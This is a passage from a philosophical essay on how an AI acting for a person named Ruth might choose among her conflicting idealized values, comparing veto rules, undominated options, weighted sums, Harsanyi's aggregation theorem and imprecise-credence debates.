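If her illness is about to become disabling, the AI may rebuild her life in either direction, because even the idealization that dislikes the result prefers it to the illness. If she is about to begin the research life, the AI may not stop her, and it may not treat her illness if that would mean giving up the post. The community-first Ruth would object to the research life, but under this rule an objection can block only a departure from the default. The undominated rule permits treatment, research and community in all four cases.

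So whoever defines the default greatly influences what the AI does. Benavoli and colleagues define the status quo as whatever the person would choose without the AI's recommendation. In their example, an online shop employee is ready to refund a customer immediately, and an AI may suggest having the customer return the product first. This definition respects the person's own decisions, but the AI has to predict them. It is also unclear what the default should be once the AI has been running Ruth's affairs for years. Defining it as what would happen if the AI stopped today would include the effects of everything the AI has already done. An AI that had wrongly enrolled her in a research programme last year might then have to leave her there.

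### Refusing to decide and picking any option

When two options are incomparable, an AI that follows the veto rule leaves the default in place, while one that follows the undominated rule may pick either.

Picking at random is sensible if the options are equally good, but being incomparable is different from being equally good. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes being indifferent between two things, where a person has determined that they are equally preferable, from being undecided, where the person has not. A small improvement shows the difference. If the weighted scores for research and community were tied, an extra tenth of a point for research would make it the better option. Without weights, adding a tenth of a point to research on every idealization gives it 12.1, 8.1 and −5.9, and it is still incomparable with community.

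*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay about AI agents whose own preferences have gaps, describes permissible prospects as those the agent doesn't mind picking between. That may be a reasonable description of an AI with no stake in the outcome. But each of Ruth's idealizations has a strong preference about whether she gets research or community, and an AI that picked one arbitrarily would be making a major decision for her without a reason that all of them could accept.

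Bradley suggests a more modest reading of the undominated rule, on which it gives reasons to reject options but doesn't endorse those that remain. A vegetarian who rejects every dish containing meat doesn't thereby consider the other dishes equally good. Some of the remaining options may be terrible. Bradley's example is a choice between two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first pays a pound if the coin lands heads once, and the second pays a pound if it lands heads ten times in a row. If the second bet also pays a penny whatever happens, it becomes undominated, because it is a penny better if the coin always lands heads or never does. Similarly, an option that scored −40, −40 and 12.01 for Ruth would be undominated, because the community-first Ruth would very slightly prefer it to everything else. It would even be E-admissible, and only the veto rule would exclude it.

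Some critics of imprecise credences object that incomparability leads to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that models of imprecise credence are meant to represent options that can't be compared, so finding some is no defect. That is a good defence of the model, but the AI still has to do something, and doing nothing has consequences too. In Ruth's case, the AI can treat her illness, which both the veto rule and the undominated rule permit, and leave the choice between research and community to her. If her only options were research and community, and neither was the default, the veto rule would give no guidance. If the AI picked freely between them instead, it would have to avoid a series of choices that leaves her worse off according to every idealization.

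### Necessary and possible preference

Decision analysts, who help people with complicated choices, separate what is settled from what is open in a similar way. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński introduced a method for this in 2008, called robust ordinal regression. A client compares a few options that she knows well, and the analyst considers every scoring function of some general type that fits her answers. The client "necessarily" prefers one option to another if the first scores at least as high on every one of these functions, and "possibly" prefers it if it does so on at least one. By this standard, Ruth necessarily prefers treatment to doing nothing. She possibly prefers research to treatment, and also possibly prefers treatment to research.

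Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give this method a foundation for choices under uncertainty. They treat necessary preference as a person's judgment about her own well-being, and possible preference as a description of what she might choose if she had to. If she necessarily prefers a to b and b to c, she also necessarily prefers a to c, but possible preferences needn't follow this rule. In their example, a consumer prefers 4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine to 3 cans and 10 bottles, but can't compare either bundle with 20 cans and 6 bottles. She might choose the 3 and 10 over the 20 and 6 on one occasion, and the 20 and 6 over the 4 and 11 on another. Together, these choices seem to favour the 3 and 10 over the 4 and 11, even though she definitely considers the 3 and 10 worse.

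An AI that learned Ruth's values from forced choices could misread such picks. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to an AI that assumes her preferences are complete, since she may choose differently each time. They propose letting people keep both options. In a simulation, an artificial decision-maker with two utility functions made 100 choices and could select more than one option each time. A program that learned from these choices recovered both functions, apart from their arbitrary scales.

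The analyst's client can also answer more questions, and each answer may eliminate some scoring functions. Suppose Ruth's answers similarly gave the AI good grounds to drop the community-first idealization. The veto rule would then permit research as well as treatment, because only the dropped idealization ruled research out. The undominated rule would permit only research, which both remaining idealizations rank first. Eliminating an idealization therefore gives an AI more options under the veto rule and fewer under the undominated rule.

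## Where would the weights come from?

A very small shift in the weights can change what the AI does. Suppose the AI gives the Ruth who moved back and forth a weight of one third and divides the other two thirds between the research-first and community-first Ruths. It chooses research if the community-first Ruth gets less than 0.343 and community if she gets more. Equal weights would give her one third, which is less than one percentage point below that threshold. The AI's designers therefore need a good reason for the particular number, whether a weight stands for a probability, a share of simulated reflections or a grant of authority.

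Carlsmith faces a similar problem when he tries to justify one idealization procedure over the others. He looks first for a justification that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes, then for one based on her actual attitudes, and finally one based on her idealized attitudes, and finds problems with each. Choosing a single procedure amounts to giving it a weight of 1, so most of these problems carry over to weights. A few are less serious for an AI that can divide the weight among several procedures.

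### Equal shares

Designers who try to avoid favouritism by giving every procedure an equal share still have to decide what counts as one procedure. Suppose the procedure that teaches Ruth about community first has two variants, one using books and the other using conversations, and both lead to the same values. Counting these separately gives four procedures with a quarter of the weight each, so the three idealizations have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Research falls from 4.67 to 2, community rises from 4.33 to 6.25, and the AI switches to community without having learned anything new about Ruth.

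Dividing an idealization does no harm if its parts share the original weight, as in the choral-music example, but if every procedure gets an equal share, the weights depend on how many procedures there are. The designers could count distinct results instead, which would restore the original weights in this case. But the two variants would rarely lead to exactly the same values, and if the Ruth who read books ended up slightly fonder of choral music, she would count separately again. The designers could then group similar idealizations together, but they would need to decide how similar idealizations must be to belong in the same group.

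Choosing weights gets harder when procedures differ by degree. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, retells the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 unit long. The probability that a cube's side is shorter than half a unit is 1/2 if you treat all lengths as equally likely, 1/4 if you treat all face areas as equally likely, and 1/8 if you treat all volumes as equally likely.

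The same thing can happen with Ruth. Suppose she ends up with the research-first values if she reads more than two books a month during her reflection, and with the community-first values if she reads fewer. The admissible procedures range from one book a month to four. If the AI spreads its weight evenly over books per month, the slower procedures, those with fewer than two books a month, get a third of the weight, and research wins with a score of 6. But the AI could just as well spread its weight evenly over the time per book, which ranges from a quarter of a month to a whole month. The slower procedures then get two thirds, and community wins with 6.33. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example from climate science, where the two quantities are how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls.

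DiGiovanni mentions a possible solution, which is to spread the weight evenly over whatever is most basic in explaining everything else. In physics, that might be the initial conditions of the fundamental particles, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for ways of reflecting. He also questions the motive for equal weights. Heads and tails are symmetrical, so it makes sense to treat them alike, but a year of solitary thought and a year of argument with friends differ in many ways that might matter.

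### Shares of simulated reflections

Simulations would at least replace a stipulated number with an observed one. But the result of reflection may depend on things that nobody would want to give authority to. Carlsmith imagines a man, Bob, whose decision about how to settle his own values varies with the weather, what he had for breakfast and the order in which he read some books. If Ruth is like Bob, an idealization could gain weight because she ate a particular breakfast in more of the simulations.

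The designers would also have to choose a setting for the reflection. Lukas Gloor's essay *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* lists many such choices. Years alone might make a person lonely or bored, but the company of loved ones could draw her toward their values. The simulation might pause the outside world while she thinks, so that nobody needs her help. Gloor suggests that reflection would then feel less like a mission and more like writing the novel you always wanted to write. If Ruth is drawn to research because a disease is killing people now, the pause could weaken that attraction just by removing the urgency.

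A view can also be common among simulated Ruths because some experiences tend to instill it. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too may consider this brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would consider it insight. In another of his examples, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come out believing that time in it is the highest good. If most of the simulations include the machine, most of the simulated Ruths may share that belief.

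To discount results like these and correct the shares, the AI would need a prior judgment about which influences are legitimate, and that judgment would largely determine the weights. One test, which Carlsmith discussed with the researcher Carl Shulman, is to distrust any persuasion that would have worked whatever its message was. But this test would also cast doubt on people's attachment to their hometowns, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. It would also fail to rule out the novel, which works only with its particular content.

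### Simplicity and full information

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence, and an AI might similarly favour procedures with short descriptions. One standard formula halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that describes it. That length depends on the programming language. If the research-first procedure is one digit shorter than the community-first procedure in one language and one digit longer in another, it gets twice the weight in the first language and half the weight in the second. With only these two idealizations, changing the language would switch the AI from research to community. DiGiovanni thinks our notion of simplicity is too vague to fix exact numbers even in physics. We can count the 17 fundamental particles of the Standard Model, but it is much less clear how to measure the complexity of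 a theory's laws.

It is also unclear why simplicity should matter here. Carlsmith points out that it may be a virtue in science because the truth about the world is often simple. That reason disappears if there is no independent truth about Ruth's values for an idealization to match. A preference for simple *values* could even be harmful. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, observes that a concept that relies on value judgments may have no short description, however much an AI knows about the world. A Ruth who wanted only to publish as many papers as possible would have simpler values than any Ruth who cared about discovery, friendship and rest.

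Of the standards that don't refer to a person's attitudes, Carlsmith finds full information the most compelling. It removes mistakes like Fred's about the diamond, so an AI has a good reason to give little weight to a version of Fred who still doesn't know which box it is in. But Ruth's three idealizations all have the same information, so this standard can't rank them. The designers could also favour the Ruth who reflected with the most empathy, the most vivid imagination or the coolest head. But Carlsmith asks why we should prefer a cool hour to a hot one. The designers couldn't answer that from the facts alone, so they would be relying on their own values or on Ruth's.

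### Closeness and endorsement

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", who has full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that perform a computation he can't explain. He says it's a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, and probably isn't conscious. The present Joe is tempted by a world of happy puppies instead, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a ridiculously severe mistake. It seems natural to give galaxy Joe less weight than someone more recognizable. Carlsmith puts more trust in an imagined "ghost" who can travel anywhere in space and time but can understand only what Carlsmith could.

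The weights can't depend on closeness alone, because the closest version of a person is the one she already is. The Fred most like the actual Fred still asks for box A. The AI would need to decide how much distance to accept for a given improvement, and how to measure distance. One Ruth might learn a single fact and leave everyone she knows because of it, while another might study for forty years and conclude that she should go on living much as she does now. The second Ruth has taken a much longer path from the present Ruth, even though her values are more familiar.

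The designers could avoid choosing a measure by asking Ruth which procedures she trusts. This is Carlsmith's second approach, and one of his objections is that she may be torn. That would be a serious problem if she had to pick one procedure, but it is less serious if she can assign weights. If she half trusts solitary study and half trusts discussion, she can give them 0.5 each without first settling the conflict. Her answer might still change from day to day, as Bob's does, and she may also be torn about how to divide the weight.

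He also objects that her opinions about procedures are only some of her attitudes, and it is unclear why they should overrule the rest. The same question arose about Ruth's craving for recognition and her wish not to crave it.

Carlsmith also worries that Ruth could never be wrong about the procedures if her present opinion of them were final. Suppose she gives solitary study a weight of 0.8 and then learns that it would leave her caring nothing for her friends. She could reasonably lower the weight for that reason. Carlsmith thinks people do reflect this way, using their values to judge a procedure as well as the procedure to judge their values. But then the weights would depend partly on the values they were supposed to help the AI choose between.

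Ruth's endorsement still has one advantage over the other sources, because the AI is making decisions about her life. If she sets rough weights after hearing where each procedure leads, the AI can justify using them because she chose them. It would have no comparable justification for weights that came from a choice of programming language. But her authority doesn't make the weights accurate, and it covers only the decisions she meant to hand over.

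### Asking the idealizations themselves

The present Ruth may not understand the procedures well enough to judge them, so the AI could ask the idealized Ruths. Carlsmith's third approach starts from this idea but quickly becomes circular, because the best procedure is the one she would choose after going through the best procedure. The AI could break the circle by accepting any procedure that the resulting Ruth endorses. But Carlsmith argues that this test is too easy to pass, since someone who could brainwash him into wanting only paperclips could probably also make him believe the brainwashing had shown him the truth.

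Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AI systems that can modify themselves. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would then do it. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would refuse to have that goal changed. Each approves of its own values, so that approval can't show whose values are better, and greater intelligence won't correct bad starting values. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests building systems that defer to what humans would endorse on reflection. That could well stop an AI from locking in its own starting values, but if Ruth would reach different values by reflecting in different ways, the AI still has to decide which to defer to.

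Weights allow a more modest version, in which each idealization divides authority among all of them. The AI looks for weights that reproduce themselves, so that each idealization receives as much authority as it gives out. If each Ruth keeps all her authority, every possible set of weights passes this test. Now take just two idealizations, and suppose that the research-first Ruth gives 1 percent of her authority to the community-first Ruth, who gives 2 percent of hers in return. The weights are stable only if

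0.01 × w₁ = 0.02 × w₂

where w₁ is the research-first Ruth's weight and w₂ the community-first Ruth's. Her weight is therefore two thirds, and the AI chooses research. If the two percentages were the other way round, it would choose community. Besides being very sensitive to small numbers, this method gives the most weight to whichever idealization yields least to the other, so a closed-minded Ruth would have an advantage over an open-minded one.

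More checking doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith considers having ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step for a thousand more. He sees no clear reason to stop there rather than use a hundred copies or a billion years. This is a problem if the final result is supposed to *define* what is valuable. An AI that only needed a better adviser than Ruth is now could stop much earlier.

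### If reflection converges

The source of the weights wouldn't matter if all of Ruth's idealizations eventually agreed, since any weights would then lead to the same choice. Computer simulations offer limited encouragement. They model reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) found that his model increased agreement but didn't produce a unique result. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter modelled a community in which each person was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult for the community to settle on a small number of them. One person's idealizations have more in common than the members of a community do, so they may converge more easily, but neither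 result supports assuming that they will.

One possible response is that a person should act as if reflection converges, even though it may not. If it does, she will miss the answer by trusting her present convictions too much. If it doesn't, all the results are equally good, so she loses nothing by having reflected.

Gloor describes this wager and argues against it in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He thinks it works only for people whose values are still unsettled, because someone with firm convictions could lose them to the rather arbitrary result of a reflection procedure, which would be a loss by her own standards. His longer essay compares her to an athlete who has decided to train for marathons. The athlete knows that sprinters are fit too and that marathon running isn't the one correct kind of fitness, but she would still lose something by giving up her training to keep an open mind.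 Carlsmith replied that it seems plausible for more confident people to be more cautious about idealization, but that such caution might be reasonable for almost anyone.

Gloor's objection seems right, and it changes what the wager requires. If Ruth had nothing to lose, she could accept the wager however unlikely convergence was. But suppose she is already sure that loyalty to her friends matters most, and that she would gain 12 if reflection converged on something better and lose 4 if it merely replaced her conviction with another. She should then accept the wager only if the probability of convergence is above one quarter. The wager was supposed to avoid the need for weights, but for someone with convictions it depends on this probability, which is just as hard to justify.

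### Precise numbers on thin evidence

These difficulties are part of a wider dispute about whether weak evidence can ever justify a precise number. Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* describes a friend who, when asked about tomorrow's weather, puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847. Most people would find this answer silly. Rounding it to 0.5 makes it sound more sensible, but some philosophers think the evidence often can't support any single number, even a rounded one.

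*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) presents the standard pair of examples. You know that one coin is fair, and all you know about the other, the mystery coin, is that its chance of landing heads is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95. Everyone agrees that your credence in heads should be 0.5 for the fair coin. James M. Joyce argues that a credence of 0.5 would be irrational for the mystery coin, even though you have no more reason to expect heads than tails, because you would be reasoning as if you had some reason to rule out the other possible chances. He thinks your credence should instead be the whole range from 0.05 to 0.95. In his terms, the evidence about the two coins has the same balance but very different weight, meaning that you have much more evidence about the fair coin.

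Joyce also shows that precise credences can commit you to definite preferences. If a coin could have any bias and you treat every bias as equally likely, then every number of heads in a hundred tosses, from 0 to 100, is also equally likely. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is therefore 17/101, slightly more than 1/6, so you should prefer betting 100 dollars on fewer than 17 heads to betting it on one face of a fair die. Joyce doubts that someone who knows nothing about the coin is entitled to such a definite preference. If an AI gave Ruth's idealizations equal weights for lack of anything better, and then chose research because it led by a third of a point, it would be basing a decision about her life on the same kind of preference.

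One reply is that the designers should just use their best guess. If forced to name a weight for the research-first Ruth, they might say 0.4, and surely that contains some information. DiGiovanni answers that a guess you would make under pressure needn't be what you believe, and that intuitions about unfamiliar subjects can be worse than chance. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that undergraduates did worse at forecasting than a dart-throwing chimpanzee would. The best forecasters of world events do much better than chance with precise numbers, but people can check those forecasts once the events have happened. If a weight is a prediction about simulated reflections, the AI can check it in a similar way, but no future event will reveal that one of Ruth's legitimate idealizations was the correct one.

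Schoenfield herself argues against requiring ranges. She assumes that rational belief aims only at accuracy, and she gives every state of belief a score from 0 to 1 for how close it is to the truth. As a precise credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its score if the coin lands heads rises continuously from 0 to 1, so some precise credence gets the same score as the range if the coin lands heads. The two must also get the same score if it lands tails, because otherwise one would be at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in one, which her assumptions exclude. That precise credence is therefore as accurate as the range however the coin lands, so accuracy alone can't require the range. This is a good reason not to call every precise credence irrational, but it doesn't show which precise weights Ruth's AI should use. It also doesn't apply to weights that grant authority, since those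 are neither accurate nor inaccurate.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, defends precise credences more directly. You can have a credence of 0.5 in heads without believing that the coin's chance of heads is 0.5, even while being sure that you know nothing about the coin. You will then respond to evidence differently than if you knew the coin was fair. If you start with every bias equally likely and see three heads in a row, your credence in a fourth should rise to 0.8, whereas it should stay at 0.5 for a coin you know is fair. You can also be unsure whether 0.5 was the rational credence to begin with. Carr's answer to Joyce's bet is that she may well be uncertain whether her evidence supports it.

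She adds that vague norms don't require vague actions. Suppose you promise someone £100 if he wears neon yellow trousers, and he arrives in a borderline pair. It may be indeterminate whether you have to pay him, but you aren't obliged to pay him in some indeterminate way, such as by hiding the money near him. Likewise, if nothing settles which weights are right, it doesn't follow that the AI must do without weights.

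But Carr deliberately doesn't say which precise credence to adopt when the evidence is unclear. That may be acceptable when a person is betting on her own coin, but in Ruth's case two teams of designers could choose different weights without either making a mistake, and her life would depend on which team built the AI.

### The line around an unweighted set

Refusing to assign weights doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because someone still has to decide which idealizations are admissible. Carr makes this objection to ranges of credence. If 0.5 is too precise for the evidence, why is a range from 0.2 to 0.8 any better, and why should it end at 0.8 rather than 0.80001? A set of idealizations also has a boundary, and where it falls can greatly affect which actions the veto rule permits.

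A fourth Ruth might come to accept illness as part of a good life and give treatment a score of −1. She would be a borderline case for the admissible set. If the designers leave her out, the veto rule permits treatment. If they include her, it permits no intervention at all. Under the weighted rule, they could give her a weight of 0.01 and divide the rest equally among the other three. The score for treatment would then fall only from 4 to 3.95. A small doubt about admissibility can therefore matter much more with an unweighted set than with a weighted one. Weights lose this advantage if a borderline idealization has enormous utilities.

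DiGiovanni accepts that the boundaries of a set are arbitrary, but he thinks a set is still less arbitrary than a single number, and that having to make some choices arbitrarily is no reason to make them all that way. His argument is plausible when it is easy to decide who belongs in the set. For example, we can exclude a brainwashed Ruth without a theory of idealization. Carlsmith also notes that people who can't agree on a voting procedure may still unanimously reject one under which they would all lose horribly. But the argument is much less convincing for the Ruth who accepts her illness, because no obvious principle admits or excludes her.

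A natural remedy is to let borderline idealizations count for less. Carr considers this for credences and argues that it gives up the original position. Once some probabilities in a range count for more than others, you can average them and act on the result, just as someone with a precise credence would. She thinks these weights are just your confidence that each credence is the one your evidence supports. That interpretation doesn't fit idealizations as well if they are all legitimate and none is uniquely correct. Even so, an AI that gave idealizations different degrees of standing would be using weights of some kind.

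Carr also objects that a set without weights discards what a person knows about relative plausibility. Suppose the AI finds that the community-first Ruth reached her values while she was unusually lonely. This makes her somewhat less credible than the other two, who seem equally credible, but it isn't enough to exclude her. A set without weights can't represent that information, so the veto rule treats her objection to research exactly as before. The weighted rule can use it even if the designers don't know exactly what her weight should be. If the other two share the remaining weight equally, research scores highest whenever her weight is below 0.345, which includes every weight lower than theirs. The designers therefore don't have to choose between 0.1 and 0.3, and an AI that considered the whole range of lower weights would also favor research.

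## Does respecting agreement already commit the AI to weights?

An AI that refuses to weight Ruth's idealizations can still respect their agreement, by preferring one option to another whenever they all do. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 shows that this comes close to committing the AI to weights. If the AI also has a complete ranking of its own and satisfies the other standard axioms of expected utility theory, it must rank options by a weighted sum of the idealizations' utilities.

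### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi was writing about a society and its members, but the mathematics is the same if one person's idealizations take the members' place. Each idealization has to rank gambles by expected utility, as Ruth's do. The AI's own ranking has to satisfy four axioms, which *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out. Completeness means, as before, that the AI can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if it considers *a* at least as good as *b*, and *b* at least as good as *c*, it considers *a* at least as good as *c*. Independence means that if it prefers *a* to *b*, it still prefers *a* when both come with the same added chance of *c*. Continuity rules out options that are infinitely better or worse than others.

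The last assumption is that whenever all the idealizations consider one gamble at least as good as another, the AI must too. The AI then ranks options by a weighted sum of the idealizations' utilities, as under the weighted rule, and no weight is negative (as stated in Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015, *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*). If the AI had to match only the idealizations' unanimous indifference, not their shared preferences, it would still use a weighted sum, but some weights could be negative, so it might favour an option because one idealization dislikes it.

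Coulhon and Mongin (1989) say that Harsanyi's first proof was faulty, but the theorem is correct. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) gives a short geometric proof, and two of Ruth's idealizations are enough to show the idea.

If we leave out the Ruth who moved back and forth, we can plot the options on a graph with the research-first Ruth's utility on the horizontal axis and the community-first Ruth's on the vertical axis. Doing nothing is at (0, 0), treatment at (4, 5), research at (12, −6) and community at (−5, 12). A gamble between two options lies on the straight line between them. For example, a coin toss between research and community is halfway along, at (3.5, 3).

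If two gambles are at the same point, both idealizations are indifferent between them, so the AI must be too. Its ranking of gambles therefore depends only on where they are on the graph. If the AI considers two different points equally good, then by independence it considers any mixture of them as good as either point, so it is indifferent along the whole straight line between them. Mixing both points with the same third option moves and shortens this line without turning it, so all the AI's lines of indifference are parallel.

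The line of indifference through treatment must slope downward (or be exactly horizontal or vertical, if one idealization has no weight). It can't enter the region above and to the right of treatment, because every point there is better according to both idealizations and the AI must prefer it. For the same reason, it can't enter the opposite region, where every point is worse. The slope gives the ratio of the weights. If the AI is indifferent to trading one point on the research-first scale for one on the community-first scale, the weights are equal and the line is x + y = 9. Research totals 12 − 6 = 6 and community totals 12 − 5 = 7, so both are on lower lines and the AI chooses treatment. With three idealizations, the line becomes a plane.

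If the AI only slightly violates the requirement to respect agreement, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a ranking violates the agreement conditions by at most a fixed amount, its utility function is within half that amount of a weighted sum.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An AI that gives the research-first Ruth 98 percent of the weight respects every agreement as fully as one that treats all three equally. The LessWrong essay *A fungibility theorem* applies a closely related result to one person who cares about several things, such as her own welfare, her family's welfare and the survival of civilization. If she isn't maximizing a weighted sum of these values, she could get more of all of them by choosing suitable weights and maximizing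 the sum. The ratio of two weights is then the rate at which she should trade one value for the other. But many rates would improve on what she does now, and the theorem doesn't determine which she should use.

It doesn't supply a common scale either. Rescaling an idealization has the same effect as changing its weight, so the AI's ranking can't show whether the AI gives the community-first Ruth three times the weight or thinks each of her points stands for three times as much. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report a broader objection from Amartya Sen, who considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. The utility numbers describe which gambles someone would accept, and it takes a further argument to show that they measure how well her life goes.

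The weights also need not be probabilities. Riedener (2021) proves a version of the theorem for an agent who is unsure which theory of value is true, which is closer to Ruth's case than a theorem about society. His version has probabilities and a common scale only because it assumes more. It gives each theory a probability from the start, and it requires the agent to rank gambles over combinations of a theory and an outcome. Some of these gambles are very odd. In one, a trustworthy demon who knows the true theory has built a button that will help an animal if one theory is true and a person if another is.

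An agent who can rank all such gambles has in effect already decided how a gain on one theory compares with a gain on another. Riedener acknowledges this. He thinks there is nothing to discover about what these comparisons mean, so we have to choose a definition, and his theorem provides one. Ruth's AI could use the same definition, but its designers would first have to say, for example, whether a 40 percent chance that research is right for her outweighs a 50 percent chance that community is, which is more or less what they wanted to learn from the theorem.

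Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Danan and colleagues note that the result becomes an impossibility theorem if people differ in their beliefs as well as their values. One reason is that people can agree by accident. Suppose the research-first Ruth wants to move to an island because she expects solitude, and the community-first Ruth because she expects close neighbours. They agree about the move, but at least one is wrong about the island.

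Idealizations that share full information should rarely disagree in this way. If they do, the AI can't respect their agreement with fixed weights. The AI researcher Andrew Critch showed that if no other policy does better by everyone's expectations, the policy must shift weight, as evidence comes in, toward whoever predicted it better. Abram Demski's essay *Complete Class* describes the odd effect this has, which is that the community-first Ruth could gain influence over how the real Ruth lives by forecasting the weather well.

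### Acting as if it had weights

Even an AI without a complete ranking may look as if it uses weights. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorems connect sensible decision rules with prior probabilities. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better in one possible world and at least as well in all the rest. In a simple version of the theorems, with finitely many worlds and actions and an agent that may choose by lottery, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, none of them zero.

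In *On expected utility, part 4*, Carlsmith describes a farmer who values only apples. In a normal world, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. In a weird world, planting apples yields no apples and planting carrots yields five. If she tosses a coin to decide what to plant, she can expect 5 apples in the normal world and 2.5 in the weird one, and no other policy improves one number without lowering the other. She is therefore acting as if the weird world were twice as likely as the normal one, because the two crops have the same expected yield only at those odds. But she may have tossed the coin because she had no idea which world she was in.

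Demski points out that the proof works for any collection of rankings that an agent has to compromise between, not only the rankings of different worlds. They could be the rankings of several people or, in Ruth's case, several idealizations. Her treatment passed the lottery test earlier, so some set of weights must make it the best option. As before, an even split between the research-first and community-first Ruths (weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5) puts treatment first, at 4.5. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also put it first, with 4.2 for treatment and 4 for each of the new lives, so choosing treatment doesn't show that the AI ignores the Ruth who moved back and forth. Many other weights would also explain the choice, as long as this Ruth has less than about 24 percent.

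Now suppose the AI was following the veto rule. The Ruth who moved back and forth had as much power as the other two, because her objection alone would have stopped the treatment. A later choice could show that the AI was using vetoes rather than weights. If the AI only has to decide whether to give Ruth the riskier treatment, with its 85 percent chance of success, this Ruth vetoes it. But under every set of weights that fits its first choice, the AI would go ahead. No single set explains both choices, so the weights that fit the first choice only described it.

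AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with maximizing a utility function, because a function could rate that exact history highest. Weighted sums of Ruth's three utility functions fit fewer histories. Suppose the AI can only do nothing, choose research or choose community, and it does nothing. No weights explain this, because at least one of the new lives scores above zero whatever the weights are.

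DiGiovanni draws a similar distinction for beliefs. The probabilities that make someone's behaviour look like expected utility maximization needn't match her actual beliefs, and he thinks complete class theorems put only very weak constraints on what she should believe. Demski himself calls the shared mathematics of beliefs and social choice an "amusing mathematical pun" and warns that the two may be different things.

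The weights that fit an AI's behaviour can also change from one choice to the next. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* observes that some bargaining procedures always pick a Pareto optimal option, but the weights that explain the picks differ between sets of options. Another participant replies that the AI could instead choose one policy for all the decisions it expects to face, and an optimal policy would then have fixed weights. That is true, but the first commenter answers that those weights would still depend on which decisions the AI expected, so the bargaining procedure isn't equivalent to maximizing any one weighted sum.

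If the weights stay fixed across many decisions, however, it matters less whether the AI "really" has them. Suppose everything it does for Ruth fits a weight of 0.9 for the research-first idealization. She could fairly ask why that version of her counts for so much, and saying that nobody typed in the number would be a poor answer.

### Giving up completeness

An AI that acts only on agreement has gaps in its ranking, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to it. Danan and colleagues show that if the idealizations' preferences are complete but the AI's are not, the AI's ranking consists of whatever a set of weightings agree on. If the set contains only one weighting, the result is Harsanyi's complete ranking. If the set contains every possible weighting, the AI ranks one option above another only when all the idealizations do. In Ruth's case, the AI's only preference would then be for treatment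 over doing nothing.

So without the completeness axiom, respecting agreement commits the AI only to a set of weightings, possibly all of them. The set is just another way of writing down the agreements the AI started with. Adding completeness forces the AI to settle on particular weights.

If the idealizations have gaps of their own, each has a set of utility functions rather than just one. Danan and colleagues show that the weights and the utility functions then can't always be separated. An idealization might get a quarter of the weight when the AI represents it by one of its functions and three quarters when the AI uses another, so it would have no single weight.

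### Giving up independence, or agreement about gambles

An AI could instead keep a complete ranking and drop independence. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the theorem to argue that an AI serving a whole population should maximize a weighted sum. A commenter objects that the AI should also leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants staples, and each has a 30 percent chance of winning a fight between them. Both would prefer a 50–50 lottery to fighting, but choosing either result outright would leave one of them worse off. An AI that must harm neither therefore has to rank the lottery above both of its results. No weighted sum can do this, because a lottery's score is the average of its results' scores. The veto rule likewise permits Ruth a coin toss between research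 and community but forbids choosing either life outright.

*Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* defends preferences like these. In its example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, would move to Boston for Bob's sake if the only other option were Atlanta, which Alice prefers. Then they learn that Bob has an 80 percent chance of getting a job he would love in California. They decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it, because Bob already had such good prospects. This violates independence, which requires that adding the same chance of California to both options not change how Atlanta compares with Boston. The essay suggests that one person could reasonably treat her different kinds of preference in the same way.

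Its rule replaces the weighted sum with a weighted geometric average. With two equally weighted idealizations, the AI multiplies their expected utilities and takes the square root. The utilities can't be negative, so suppose that for each of the two idealizations on the graph, the worst option has utility 0. Research is then worth 17 to one and 0 to the other, while community is worth 0 and 18 respectively. Both lives score 0 because each is worth 0 to one of the idealizations. A coin toss between them has expected utilities of 8.5 and 9, so it scores √(8.5 × 9) ≈ 8.75. The rule drops independence and is sensitive to fairness, but someone still has to set the weights.

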